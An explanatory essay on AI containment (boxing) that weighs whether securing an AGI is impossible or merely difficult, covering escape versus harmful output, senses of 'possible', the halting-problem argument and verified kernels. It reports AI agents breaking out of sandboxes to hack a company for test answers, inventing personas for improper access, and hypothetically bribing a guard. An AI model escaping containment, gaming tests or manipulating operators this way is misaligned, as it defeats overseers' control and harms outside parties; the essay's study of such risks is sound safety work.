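# Is Secure Containment of AGI Impossible or Only Difficult?

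## What AI containment is and who disagrees about it

AI containment means running an AI system behind barriers, so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators allow. People in the field also call it boxing or confinement. An effective barrier works regardless of the system's goals. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to make those goals acceptable, so that safety does not depend on barriers alone.

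Most of the argument concerns systems at or above human level. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and a superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all of it. Some authors say that no barrier can hold a superintelligence. Others say that a good enough barrier could exist but would be hard to build, costly to use and easy to get wrong. Both groups tend to say that "containment won't work", which makes their disagreement easy to miss. Only the second claim gives engineers a reason to build a barrier, and it leaves them many problems to solve.

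A *setup* is the whole arrangement that contains an AI system: hardware, software, rules, permitted channels and people. When a company tests a new model, the model runs on physical computers, usually many in one data centre, inside a software barrier. This barrier is most often a *sandbox*, which the columnist Parmy Olson, in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face*, describes as "virtual machines, network rules and permission systems all written by humans". (A virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one.) In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) sort the available barriers into five kinds, from cutting the network cable to emulating the processor one instruction at a time, and advise combining different kinds so that one bug does not breach them all.

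The setup also has *permitted output*, which is anything the system is allowed to send outside, such as a typed answer, a test score, or a file of code. Its *operators* are the people who read that output or can change the restrictions. An operator who knows the firewall password is part of the barrier, just as the firewall is.

Definitions of containment differ in what they include. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, includes both the restricted environment and the control of information that crosses its boundary. In *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, Pittman and Soboleski (2018) searched the literature for recurring concepts, complained of its "myriad definitions", and concluded that any containment involves humans, the AGI and the digital environment they share. Including humans seems right, since several of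 the failures described below involve them.

### Escape and harmful output

An *escape* happens when the system affects the outside through a path that the setup's designers meant to close, or gets an operator to open one. A real escape happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside a sandbox. By Olson's account, the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. They had inferred that its servers might hold the answers to the test. Five years earlier, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reported that AI systems either made no attempt to escape or lacked the ability to break out of their simulations.

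An AI can escape containment without defeating a security barrier. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that one of its Claude models had reached external systems during a test. IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* attributes this to an evaluation partner that had exposed live infrastructure by mistake. It still counts as an escape because the designers had meant to close that path. Olson mentions another kind of escape, which researchers demonstrated on AI coding tools. The AI stayed inside its sandbox but got trusted software on the outside to run code it had written. The file was allowed out, but nobody had meant anything to execute it. An operator can also let the AI out. The 2024 survey describes a hypothetical system that offers a guard a cure for a relative's incurable disease in exchange for its freedom.

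*Harmful output* is damage done through the permitted output, without any escape. The standard illustration is an *oracle*, an AI system that may only answer questions. Suppose that operators ask a contained oracle to design a cheaper chemical for treating drinking water, and the design has a defect that poisons people three years later. The sandbox held and the operators followed every rule, but the harm came through the approved channel. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists dangers of this sort that remain when a system can only answer questions: traps, social engineering (manipulating people into doing what the manipulator wants), and people coming to depend on the machine.

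Social engineering can lead to either kind of failure. An oracle that persuades an operator to connect a cable has escaped, while one that persuades him to follow ruinous advice has produced harmful output. Classifying an incident sometimes requires knowing what the designers intended. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found agents inventing online personas during its tests to gain improper access to real people and companies. This was harmful output if the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, but an escape if they had meant to keep the agents offline. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, because a stronger sandbox does not prevent bad answers.

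### What "sufficiently secure" has to specify

Nobody can check a company's claim that its sandbox is secure unless the company specifies the AI system, how it will be used, over what period, what counts as failure, and the maximum probability of failure. A setup is *sufficiently secure* if its probability of failure is no higher than that maximum for the specified system, use and period.

More capable AI systems need stronger containment. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* grades systems by their potential to escape. Conventional software is at level 0 and needs only ordinary cybersecurity. Level 2 systems deliberately look for ways to hack their environment. The paper places AGI at level 3, where robust security has to cover software, hardware and the manipulation of staff. Babcock and colleagues similarly divide containment methods into "light" and "heavy". Light containment uses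 firewalls and ordinary sandboxes, and they doubt that it would be enough for a superintelligence. Heavy containment requires a barrier that its builders have strong theoretical reason to think nobody can get around, such as a setup that releases only a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order.

How a contained system is used determines what information must go in and out. A system that solves fixed puzzles needs a far narrower channel than one that writes software for a bank.

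Whether containment has failed depends on what counts as failure, which is easy to overlook and should be written down beforehand. An air gap, meaning physical disconnection from outside networks, is meant to keep an AI off the internet. Babcock and colleagues point out that it does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring systems, or the hardware, which an AI could modify to persist there. A lab could keep its model off the internet for a month and still get test results that the model had falsified.

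The last element is the tolerated probability of failure. Babcock and colleagues repeat the common saying that perfect security is impossible, but add that against a superhuman opponent "it's important to get very close". Most discussions don't give a number for how close.

Two cases show how much hangs on these choices. The entries below are illustrative.

| | Two-week test of a new model | Permanent confinement of a superintelligence |
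|---|---|---|
| Capability | Somewhat above models the lab already knows | Far above the best people, and perhaps still rising |
| Use | A fixed list of test tasks, read by a few trained staff | Advice and designs that people act on |
| Period | Fourteen days, then the lab switches it off | No end date |
| Failure | Any effect outside the test network, or falsified results | The same, plus any harmful output |
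| Tolerated probability | Perhaps 1 in 1,000 | As near zero as anyone can get |

The longer containment must last, the harder it is. Suppose a setup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given fortnight and, generously, that this chance never grows and each fortnight is independent of the others. A century contains about 2,600 fortnights, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^2600, or roughly 93%. The same hardware and staff could therefore be good enough for the fortnight-long test but very likely to fail over a century, even if the AI never becomes more capable.

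Some of the best-known pessimism is about permanent containment, the right-hand column. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs arguments that AI commentators made in podcast interviews. It reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee such control, developers would have to write the most complex software ever made with zero bugs and keep it that way for a hundred years or more. Someone could accept this argument and still think the two-week test feasible. Equally, a lab that gets through a hundred such tests has learned little about permanent containment.

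### From computer security to AI

The containment problem is older than the worry about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on his own confidential data. The program could harm him by doing the job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work produces wrong results that the customer can complain about, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, and he set it aside. The *confinement problem* is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak the data. His division is close to the later one between harmful output and escape, and much of the literature after him also focused on escape.

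Lampson wrote that total isolation would solve the problem but was "quite impractical". He argued that a trustworthy operating system could instead block the leaks, including those through *covert channels*, paths that carry information though nobody meant them to. He conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way of finding every such path in even a moderately complex system. For a customer who could not afford full enforcement, he suggested limiting the leakage and accepting what remained. The view that confinement is possible but difficult, and that a system can be secure enough while still leaking a little, was therefore there from the start.

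In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler suggested confining machines more intelligent than humans so that people could study their outputs and use them safely. The explicit link to computer security came later. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" form of machine superintelligence, and Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, then defined an Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem and proposed a protocol that might delay harm from such a machine while people benefited from it. Some later work keeps Lampson's concern with secrets. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), for instance, defines a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information, either during its computation or in its answers.

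Lampson's program was the tool of a dishonest owner who wanted the customer's data. Most authors on AI containment focus instead on a program that is itself the adversary, and on what it could do with a leak.

Later work on AGI mostly starts from the definition of containment in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy. They expect careful teams to test an AGI at length before using it, but recognize that testing a system of human level or above may itself be dangerous. So they ask how to build a container in which researchers can run those tests safely and reliably without knowing the system's motives or the extent of its abilities. Under their 2017 guidelines, the barriers must prevent the system from falsifying tests or monitoring, grabbing more computing resources, hiding dormant copies of itself in the built-in software of devices, or hacking computers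 on the internet.

Babcock and colleagues say that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They want a container in which researchers can develop AGIs with better safety properties, such as learning what people value and not resisting correction. They write that an AGI with both properties would not need a container, but they doubt that anyone's first attempt will produce such an AGI, given how software projects usually go.

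### The positions

The escapes of 2026 revived the dispute. On 30 September, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) set out to judge the dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, noting that he tries hard not to work on AI. The participants hold roughly four views, and some have held more than one.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that containment is impossible in principle, using computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot compute. Yampolskiy has moved towards this view over the years, though his wording is inconsistent. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that researchers have found boxing "unlikely to be successful, meaning powerful AI systems are uncontainable". Here he infers that containment is impossible from the finding that it is unlikely to work.

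A larger group thinks containment is hopeless against a superintelligence but useful until one exists. Babcock and colleagues hold this view. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* says that an AGI cannot be confined indefinitely, but that people could benefit from a contained one in a limited capacity. The entry on boxing at LessWrong, an online forum, says that long-term success is unlikely but that boxing may add some safety. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy hopes only to give researchers "a little more time". Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, seemed close to this view in August 2026, when he said he did not expect people to keep control of AIs by "just outthinking them so they can't escape".

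Others treat containment as possible but difficult, an engineering problem that needs money and time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls secure containment of risky systems "a growing challenge" and lists it among the problems to work on, which suggests its contributors think success is possible. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, considers a box a poor solution by itself but thinks a good one could stop some dangerous AIs as an extra layer of protection. He borrows from nuclear safety engineering to design it.

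The remaining view is that containment may well be possible but is beside the point, either because a system that never escapes can still do damage through its answers or because the real shortage is of something other than containment. Ritika Verma (2026) takes a related view in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. She observes that labs hurried to tighten containment after the summer's breakouts, while the ability to detect a loss of control fell behind what the systems can do.

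## What "possible" can mean in a claim about containment

Someone who says that containing a superintelligence is impossible may mean that the idea contradicts itself, that no company has the budget for it, or something in between. A mathematician might prove the contradiction, but checking the budget claim requires looking at companies' accounts.

### Four senses of "possible"

*Logical possibility* is the weakest kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines something as logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A setup that sends answers out and also sends nothing out is therefore logically impossible. Something is *physically possible* if it is also consistent with the laws of physics. The encyclopedia's entry *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the example of a train travelling at 150 mph. Something is *technically possible* if people could do it with tools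 they have or can foresee, and *practically possible* if they could do it with the money, time and institutions they actually have. Another entry, *Varieties of Modality*, similarly distinguishes between what people can't do because of technological limits and what they can't do because of practical obstacles.

A plan can be logically possible but physically impossible. For example, operators on Earth might want to shut down an AI on Mars at the moment it misbehaves. This involves no contradiction, but no signal travels faster than light, so the news takes at least three minutes to reach Earth and the shutdown command takes at least three more to get back.

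A mathematical proof that no information can leave a data centre except through the permitted output would have to cover the heat, radio waves, power use and timing of every chip. No known law of physics forbids a data centre that meets this standard, but nobody has the tools to produce the proof. Whether the proof counts as technically possible depends on how far ahead one considers "foreseeable", so two people can disagree about it while agreeing on every fact about present technology.

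An underground bunker with its own power supply, metal shielding against radio waves and guards who search everyone at the door is technically possible, since builders know how to make every part of it. Whether it is practically possible depends on who is attempting it and when. It is not for a start-up with twenty staff that has to test its model in six weeks, but it might be for a government with five years. Some containment passes all four tests. For example, almost anyone could run a small present-day model for an afternoon on a computer with no network hardware.

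Anything practically possible is also possible in the other three senses, and anything logically impossible is impossible in all four. A contradiction rules out every setup forever, while a missing tool rules out a setup only until somebody makes the tool. So an argument from missing tools or money can't support a conclusion about logic or physics, though writers on containment sometimes use one that way. Yampolskiy, for example, compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would break a law of physics, but the bug-free software that he says permanent control would need would not. That software may well be beyond anyone's ability, but this would make it technically or practically impossible, not physically impossible as the comparison implies.

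### Possibility, knowledge and likelihood

A setup can be secure without anyone knowing it. Suppose a team closes its last covert channel by luck, without the rigorous search method that Lampson doubted anyone would find. The setup is now secure, but the team can't distinguish it from one with a channel still open. A secure setup that nobody can recognise is little help to a lab deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence.

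People also say "it's possible that the sandbox will hold" when they only mean that they know of no flaw in it. This is *epistemic possibility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes as possibility relative to what an agent knows. It is a report of somebody's ignorance, and it can change overnight without any change to the sandbox. The same goes for "nobody has shown that containment is possible", which is compatible with its being possible and with its being impossible. (Who ought to supply the proof is a separate dispute.)

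Likelihood differs from all four senses of "possible." Suppose the only way out of a setup is a door that opens to a twenty-digit password, and the AI gets one guess. A correct guess is possible in all four senses, because the AI only has to type the right digits, but the chance is 1 in 10^20. "The AI could escape" is therefore true of every setup with a password, so it doesn't help the operators decide whether to worry. "The setup could hold" is equally uninformative, because even if a lab left the door open all night, the AI could still be inside in the morning.

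### Which AI, and which setup?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the title of the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, could express at least four claims, because it does not specify whether one superintelligence or every superintelligence would escape, or from which setups. To separate these claims, let E(a, s) mean that an AI *a*, if people ran it in a setup *s* for a stated use and period, would escape with more than the tolerated probability. Let C(a) be the AI's capability and U(s) the setup's usefulness, with *c* and *u* as chosen thresholds. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some".

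| Claim | In symbols | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perfect setup: for every setup, some possible AI escapes it | ∀s ∃a E(a, s) | A method that takes any setup and describes an AI that gets out of it | One setup that holds every possible AI |
| Master key: some possible AI escapes every setup | ∃a ∀s E(a, s) | One AI, plus an argument that covers setups nobody has designed yet | For each possible AI, some setup that holds it |
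| Threshold: every AI above a given capability escapes every setup | ∀a ∀s (if C(a) > c, then E(a, s)) | A reason why capability above *c* always brings escape with it | One AI above *c* and one setup that holds it |
| Useful setup: every AI above a given capability escapes every setup that is useful enough | ∀a ∀s (if C(a) > c and U(s) > u, then E(a, s)) | A measure of usefulness, and a reason why any setup that useful leaves a way out | One AI above *c* and one sufficiently useful setup that holds it |

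The no-perfect-setup claim, that every setup has some possible program that escapes it, is easy to confuse with the master-key claim, that one program escapes every setup. The first does not imply the second. Suppose there are 10^20 setups, identical except that each has a different twenty-digit password, and each locks for good after three wrong guesses. Suppose also that the password is the only way out. For each setup, some possible program escapes because it happens to have the right digits in its code. But no program escapes them all. A program that makes three fixed guesses opens at most three of the setups, and one that guesses at random has a 3 in 10^20 chance against any of them.

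This also shows how limited the no-perfect-setup claim is. The program with the password in its code need not be intelligent, and no lab is likely to build it by accident. Similarly, the argument from undecidability is that every checking procedure fails to give the right answer about some program. A further argument is needed to show that a procedure would fail on the particular AI that a lab wants to run.

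The threshold claim is the strongest of the four. If an AI above the threshold is possible at all, the threshold claim implies each of the others, but refuting it doesn't refute them. If a lab held one superintelligence securely in one setup, the threshold claim would be false, but a different AI might still escape that setup, or every setup. A setup that held every possible AI, however, would refute the no-perfect-setup claim, the master-key claim and the threshold claim.

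One candidate for such a setup is to run the AI for one second in a shielded vault a mile underground, let nobody see any output, and then melt the computer. It is hard to see how any amount of intelligence would help the AI escape unless it can exploit unknown physics. If the vault works, it refutes all three of those claims, but it shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about superintelligence, because nobody would build one to use it this way. The vault doesn't refute the useful-setup claim, which is probably what most pessimists have in mind. That claim can't be tested until they say how useful a setup must be. A setup that returns one yes-or-no answer a day, for example, might meet only a low standard.

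The escape of OpenAI's agents from their sandbox in July 2026 showed that some AIs escape some setups, which is a weaker claim than any in the table. A test in which the sandbox holds is equally narrow evidence, except that a single well-verified success with an AI above the threshold would refute the threshold claim. All four claims also have counterparts about harmful output, which evidence about escape doesn't settle.

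### What it takes to be able to contain an AGI

"We can contain an AGI" attributes an ability to somebody, and abilities seem to require more than possibility. In *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, Kenny (1976) thought that the "can" of ability does not follow the same formal rules as other kinds of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime. The throw was possible, since it happened, but the player still lacks the ability to hit the bull. In many systems of modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity), whatever is true is also possible, written A → ◇A. Kenny denied that this rule holds when ◇ means "is able to".

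A lab that runs an AGI for two weeks without an escape may be in the darts player's position. Perhaps there was an open port and the AGI never looked for it. The two weeks prove that containing this AGI was possible, in all four senses, but not that the lab is able to contain it. Pessimists likewise have to accept that an AI that gets out once because a contractor left a cable plugged in hasn't shown an ability to escape.

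In Kenny's other example, which uses a pack of cards, he can on request pick out a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick out a red card on request, or a black one. The same pattern occurs in security. A lab might be able to ensure that every attack either fails or sets off an alarm, without being able to ensure either outcome in particular, because the attacker's choices decide which one happens. Such a lab can avoid being taken by surprise, but saying it can contain the AI would be an overstatement.

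One objection to Kenny is that, in an ordinary sense, people are able to do whatever they do. Alfred Mele calls this *simple* ability, and anyone who rolls a six has the simple ability to roll one. He distinguishes it from *intentional* ability, which requires some control over the result. Another reply, by Mark Brown, still explains ability in terms of possibility but requires success across a whole set of possible situations instead of just one. Romy Jaster's "success view" is similar. In a simplified version, someone is able to do a thing if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to.

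Jaster's version fits containment better than Kenny's example alone, because requiring success in a "sufficiently high proportion" of situations resembles tolerating some probability of failure. The difficulty is deciding which situations are relevant. Unlike a dartboard, a capable AI may search for the one situation in a million in which the setup fails, so a lab that counted random situations would overrate its ability to contain the AI.

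### Trying, and not trying

Most labs have never tried very hard to contain anything, so their record is a poor guide to what they could do. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) allows for this by defining an action as feasible if the agent would have a reasonable probability of success on trying. The paper distinguishes feasibility from both logical possibility and likelihood. It is logically possible for someone who knows no medicine to perform brain surgery successfully, but it isn't feasible. A father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game, yet it is feasible for him to go.

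Under this definition, containing an AGI is possible if we would have a reasonable chance of succeeding if we tried. Neither carelessness nor luck at today's labs is evidence about whether that is true. But the definition doesn't specify how much effort counts as trying or what chance of success is reasonable. Trying could mean installing a firewall and sending a memo, or spending a tenth of the company's budget for five years. A chance of success that is reasonable for a hockey game could be reckless for containing a superintelligence.

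The best-known problem with the definition is that some agents are unable to try. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* gives the example of a Michael Phelps with a pathological phobia of jellyfish. A swimmer is drowning among harmless jellyfish, and Phelps would easily save him if he tried, but the phobia prevents him from trying. The rescue counts as feasible under the definition, which seems wrong to many people. Similarly, a company whose investors would replace any chief executive who proposed a long delay for security work may be unable to try containment, even if it would succeed by trying.

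Southwood also points out that an ability must belong to an agent, which seems a more serious problem here. The "we" in "we can contain an AGI" might be one laboratory, one government or the human species, and the human species isn't an agent. Southwood adds that even if each member of a group can feasibly do its part, the members may not be able to work together as the task requires. Brennan and Southwood had noted that people who say "we ought to" often "really have in mind some specific 'theys'".

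*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith) defines a feasible state of affairs, roughly, as one that "we could actually bring about". *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) restates and defends this account. *Hard constraints*, such as the laws of logic and physics, determine whether an outcome is feasible at all. *Soft constraints* make it more or less feasible, and include economic, institutional and cultural circumstances and other people's motives, though not one's own. People can overcome soft constraints with time, as when someone who speaks no Portuguese studies it and becomes fluent. For an AGI lab, the speed of light is a hard constraint and a hostile board is a soft one. Time can also work against the lab, because the AI it has to contain may improve faster than the lab's security.

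David Wiens objects that the division is misleading, because there are hard limits on money, institutions and technology too, and because two goals that are each achievable may not be achievable together. Silva replies that such limits were hard constraints all along. He adds that the relevant resources are those of the agent in question, and that one should assess each goal separately before asking which goals fit together. That advice is sensible for baking a cake, which is his example, but it suits AGI less well. If ten laboratories are building AGI and there are only enough first-rate security engineers to staff three, any one laboratory could contain its system, but all ten could not do so at once. Wiens's question about joint achievement is then the urgent one, because a single escape might be enough for disaster.

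Many arguments against containment are predictions that people won't bother with it, for example that labs will cut corners because rivals are close behind and security is slow. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that "won't" is no evidence of "can't", since people often fail to do things they could do easily. By his definition, people are able to do something if and only if they would usually succeed if they tried and didn't give up. He agrees with Kenny that succeeding by luck doesn't show ability. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but that doesn't mean they have the ability to do so. He goes further than most by allowing that someone may be able to do something even when she can't bring herself to do it. Wiens disputes this step, and Estlund (2015) defends it in *Reply to Wiens*.

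Estlund is writing about what justice may demand of people, and his distinction between being unable and being unwilling seems right for questions of blame. A company that could have contained its AGI but didn't want to pay for it has no excuse. The distinction matters much less to someone forecasting whether the AGI will get out, because a missing safeguard leaves the same gap whether the company couldn't build it or chose not to. Estlund grants that a proposal for an institution is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave.

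He also discusses a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter that applies well to containment. Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a book review and write it. But if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it. Many people conclude that he ought not to accept, even though accepting and writing would be best. Similarly, a company might be able to build an AGI and contain it, but be certain to neglect the containment once the AGI exists. In that case, showing that the company could do both would not show that it ought to build the AGI.

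### Four questions for an impossibility claim

Anyone who meets the claim that containment is impossible can ask:

1. In which sense: logical, physical, technical or practical? If practical, for whom and by when? And is the obstacle that they can't, or that they won't?
2. With which quantifiers? Does some AI escape, or every AI above some level? From every setup, or only from the useful ones?
3. Which system is inside, and how capable is it?
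4. What will people use it for, over what period, and what probability of failure will they accept?

People often say that there is always a bug, so no box can hold a superintelligence. Software without bugs is logically and physically possible, so this claim must be about what programmers can achieve. Even if every setup has a flaw, it doesn't follow that the AI inside can find and reach it before the operators switch the machine off. The claim also doesn't specify what the AI is used for, and if it isn't used at all, the vault a mile underground may be a counterexample. A more complete version might be that, with any software people can foreseeably write, every setup that lets a superintelligence give engineering advice for a year contains a flaw that the superintelligence would probably find and exploit in that year. That may be true, and a security engineer could start to investigate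 it.

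## The argument that containment is mathematically impossible

The case for impossibility in principle rests on a theorem from the 1930s that no computer program can correctly predict the behaviour of every other program. Alfonseca and colleagues argue from this that nobody can build a perfect container for a superintelligence. The theorem is beyond dispute, but people disagree about whether containing an AI requires that kind of prediction.

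### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, or *halts*, almost at once. A program that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never halts. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they halt. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first exception, halts only if the conjecture is false.

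The *halting problem* is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program halts on that input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists. The proof starts by supposing that one does:

1. Call the procedure H. For any program P and input I, H(P, I) returns "halts" or "runs forever", and the answer is always right.
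2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as the input to another program, or to itself.
3. Write a program G that takes the text of any program P, computes H(P, P), and then does the opposite of the prediction. If H returned "halts", G loops forever. If H returned "runs forever", G halts.
4. Run G on its own text. If H(G, G) returns "halts", G loops forever, and if it returns "runs forever", G halts. H is wrong either way, which contradicts step 1.

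The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so a faster computer or a more intelligent designer wouldn't help. But H fails on G because G's author built it around H, and a different procedure could be right about G. For any one program and input, either a procedure that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" gives the correct answer. People may not know which one is right, as with the Goldbach program, but that doesn't make the case undecidable, because only a problem with infinitely many cases can be undecidable.

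Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will run forever.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

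Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the standard proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The property of printing "hello" for every input can serve as an example. To find out whether a program P halts on input I, one can build a program M that ignores its own input, runs P on I, discards the result, and then prints "hello". If P halts, M has the property, but if P runs forever, M prints nothing and lacks it. A procedure that could determine whether any given program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem. The same construction works for other properties, with the roles swapped if a program that prints nothing has the property.

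The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita's example is whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can determine by counting. Alfonseca and colleagues miss this exception when they describe the theorem as covering any non-trivial property. The exception matters for security because "this program contains no network command" is a rule about text, so a checker can enforce it by reading the program.

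### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligence as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE if it won't. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it if Harm returns FALSE. They assume, for the sake of argument, that there is a definition of harm precise enough for a program to use.

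Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I for it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any routine that harms people and takes a finite time. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer in finite time for every program and input.
2. Give it HaltHarm as the program and the pair (T, I) as the input.
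3. Running T on I harms nobody, because that computation has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches its second line.
4. It reaches its second line only if T halts on I.
5. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I. Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such function exists.

If T is the Goldbach program, for example, a correct answer from Harm would settle Goldbach's conjecture.

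So far this is a result about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that, because R and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, R must be able to simulate a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The possible inputs D must include everything such a machine could take as input, and R's language must contain HarmHumans(). From this they infer that no algorithm solves the containment problem and conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

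### What the proof assumes

The paper's definition of containment is unusually demanding. A machine counts as containable only if a control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A checker that blocks every harmful program and a few harmless ones fails this test. A checker that lets nothing harmful through is trivial to write, since it can block everything. The theorem implies that any checker with no dangerous errors must wrongly block some harmless programs or leave them waiting forever, but it doesn't establish whether those programs would be useful.

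The definition also shifts the question from whether people can contain an AI to whether they can tell if it is safe to release. Before the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues suppose a best case in which people *can* perfectly contain a superintelligence, and ask whether experts testing it in containment could reliably tell when to let it out. The proof itself depends on a working barrier, since step 3 assumes that T can run without affecting anything outside.

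Another premise is that the checker must never be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that accepting approximate answers might at best allow "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". A low enough error rate could still make a setup sufficiently secure. The researchers point out that people run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, and none has. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which could adapt. Their doubt is reasonable, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle whether they are right.

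The assumption that a superintelligence may run any program could mean that it is able to run every program or that it will actually run whichever one causes trouble. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but that doesn't make it impossible to predict what a given laptop will do this afternoon. On a stronger reading of the assumption, a single AI faithfully executes any program its users submit, and those programs can call HarmHumans(). No procedure can then sort all possible requests to that AI into harmful and harmless. Undecidability can therefore arise for a single AI, provided that it receives unlimited inputs and obeys them all.

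Even on that reading, the argument requires HarmHumans() to be available to the AI. The paper makes it part of the AI's language, but a barrier is meant to remove such operations. If the AI's computer has no connection to a power station, a program written to shut down the station cannot do so.

Alfonseca and colleagues also consider *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. They set it aside because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they argue, would need an unrestricted programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This is a claim about usefulness, and no theorem in the paper supports it. An AI that proposed vaccine candidates from a fixed library of data might be very valuable without live sensors.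 At most, the argument supports the claim that no *useful* setup can contain a superintelligence.

Alfonseca and colleagues also make a more practical argument, based on *busy beavers*. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all those with the same number of states that eventually halt, leaves the most symbols on its tape. No algorithm can recognise every busy beaver. For any fixed number of states, some algorithm can recognise the busy beavers, but its complexity must grow without limit as the number of states grows. They think that inspecting a superintelligence for harm would be harder still. They may be right, but size alone doesn't make a program hard to analyse. For example, a program with a million lines that each print a full stop is easy to analyse. The busy beaver comparison is evidence that inspection could be extremely difficult, but not that containment is impossible,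 which is the conclusion in the paper's title.

### A checker for every program, or a proof about one

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes its relevance. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Programmers can also write code that is easier to verify.

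CSER also objects to the assumption that the AI can run any program. It argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people could work through any program by hand, but they have reasons for choosing which ones to follow, so nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

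The point about particular programs only partly answers the stronger reading above, in which one fixed AI executes whatever users submit, but the point about subroutines does answer it if engineers impose the restriction. CSER also expects that even a more general AI would mostly run programs that are likely to finish and to help with its task. Relying on that expectation is less secure than imposing a restriction, especially now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code.

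Even when we have a particular program, we may not have a proof about it. A large neural network is a particular program, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that were set by training rather than chosen by engineers. CSER grants that complexity can make programs unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. For containment, however, the proof can be about the barrier instead of the network, and the barrier is a far smaller program that people write themselves.

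The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system *kernel*, the core software that controls which parts of memory and which devices each program can use. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, behaves as a mathematical specification requires. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because they were proving something about one program, which they had designed with the proof in mind. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 prevents programs from changing or reading data that they have no permission to access. A sandbox has to provide this kind of separation, and the proof holds however intelligent the confined program is.

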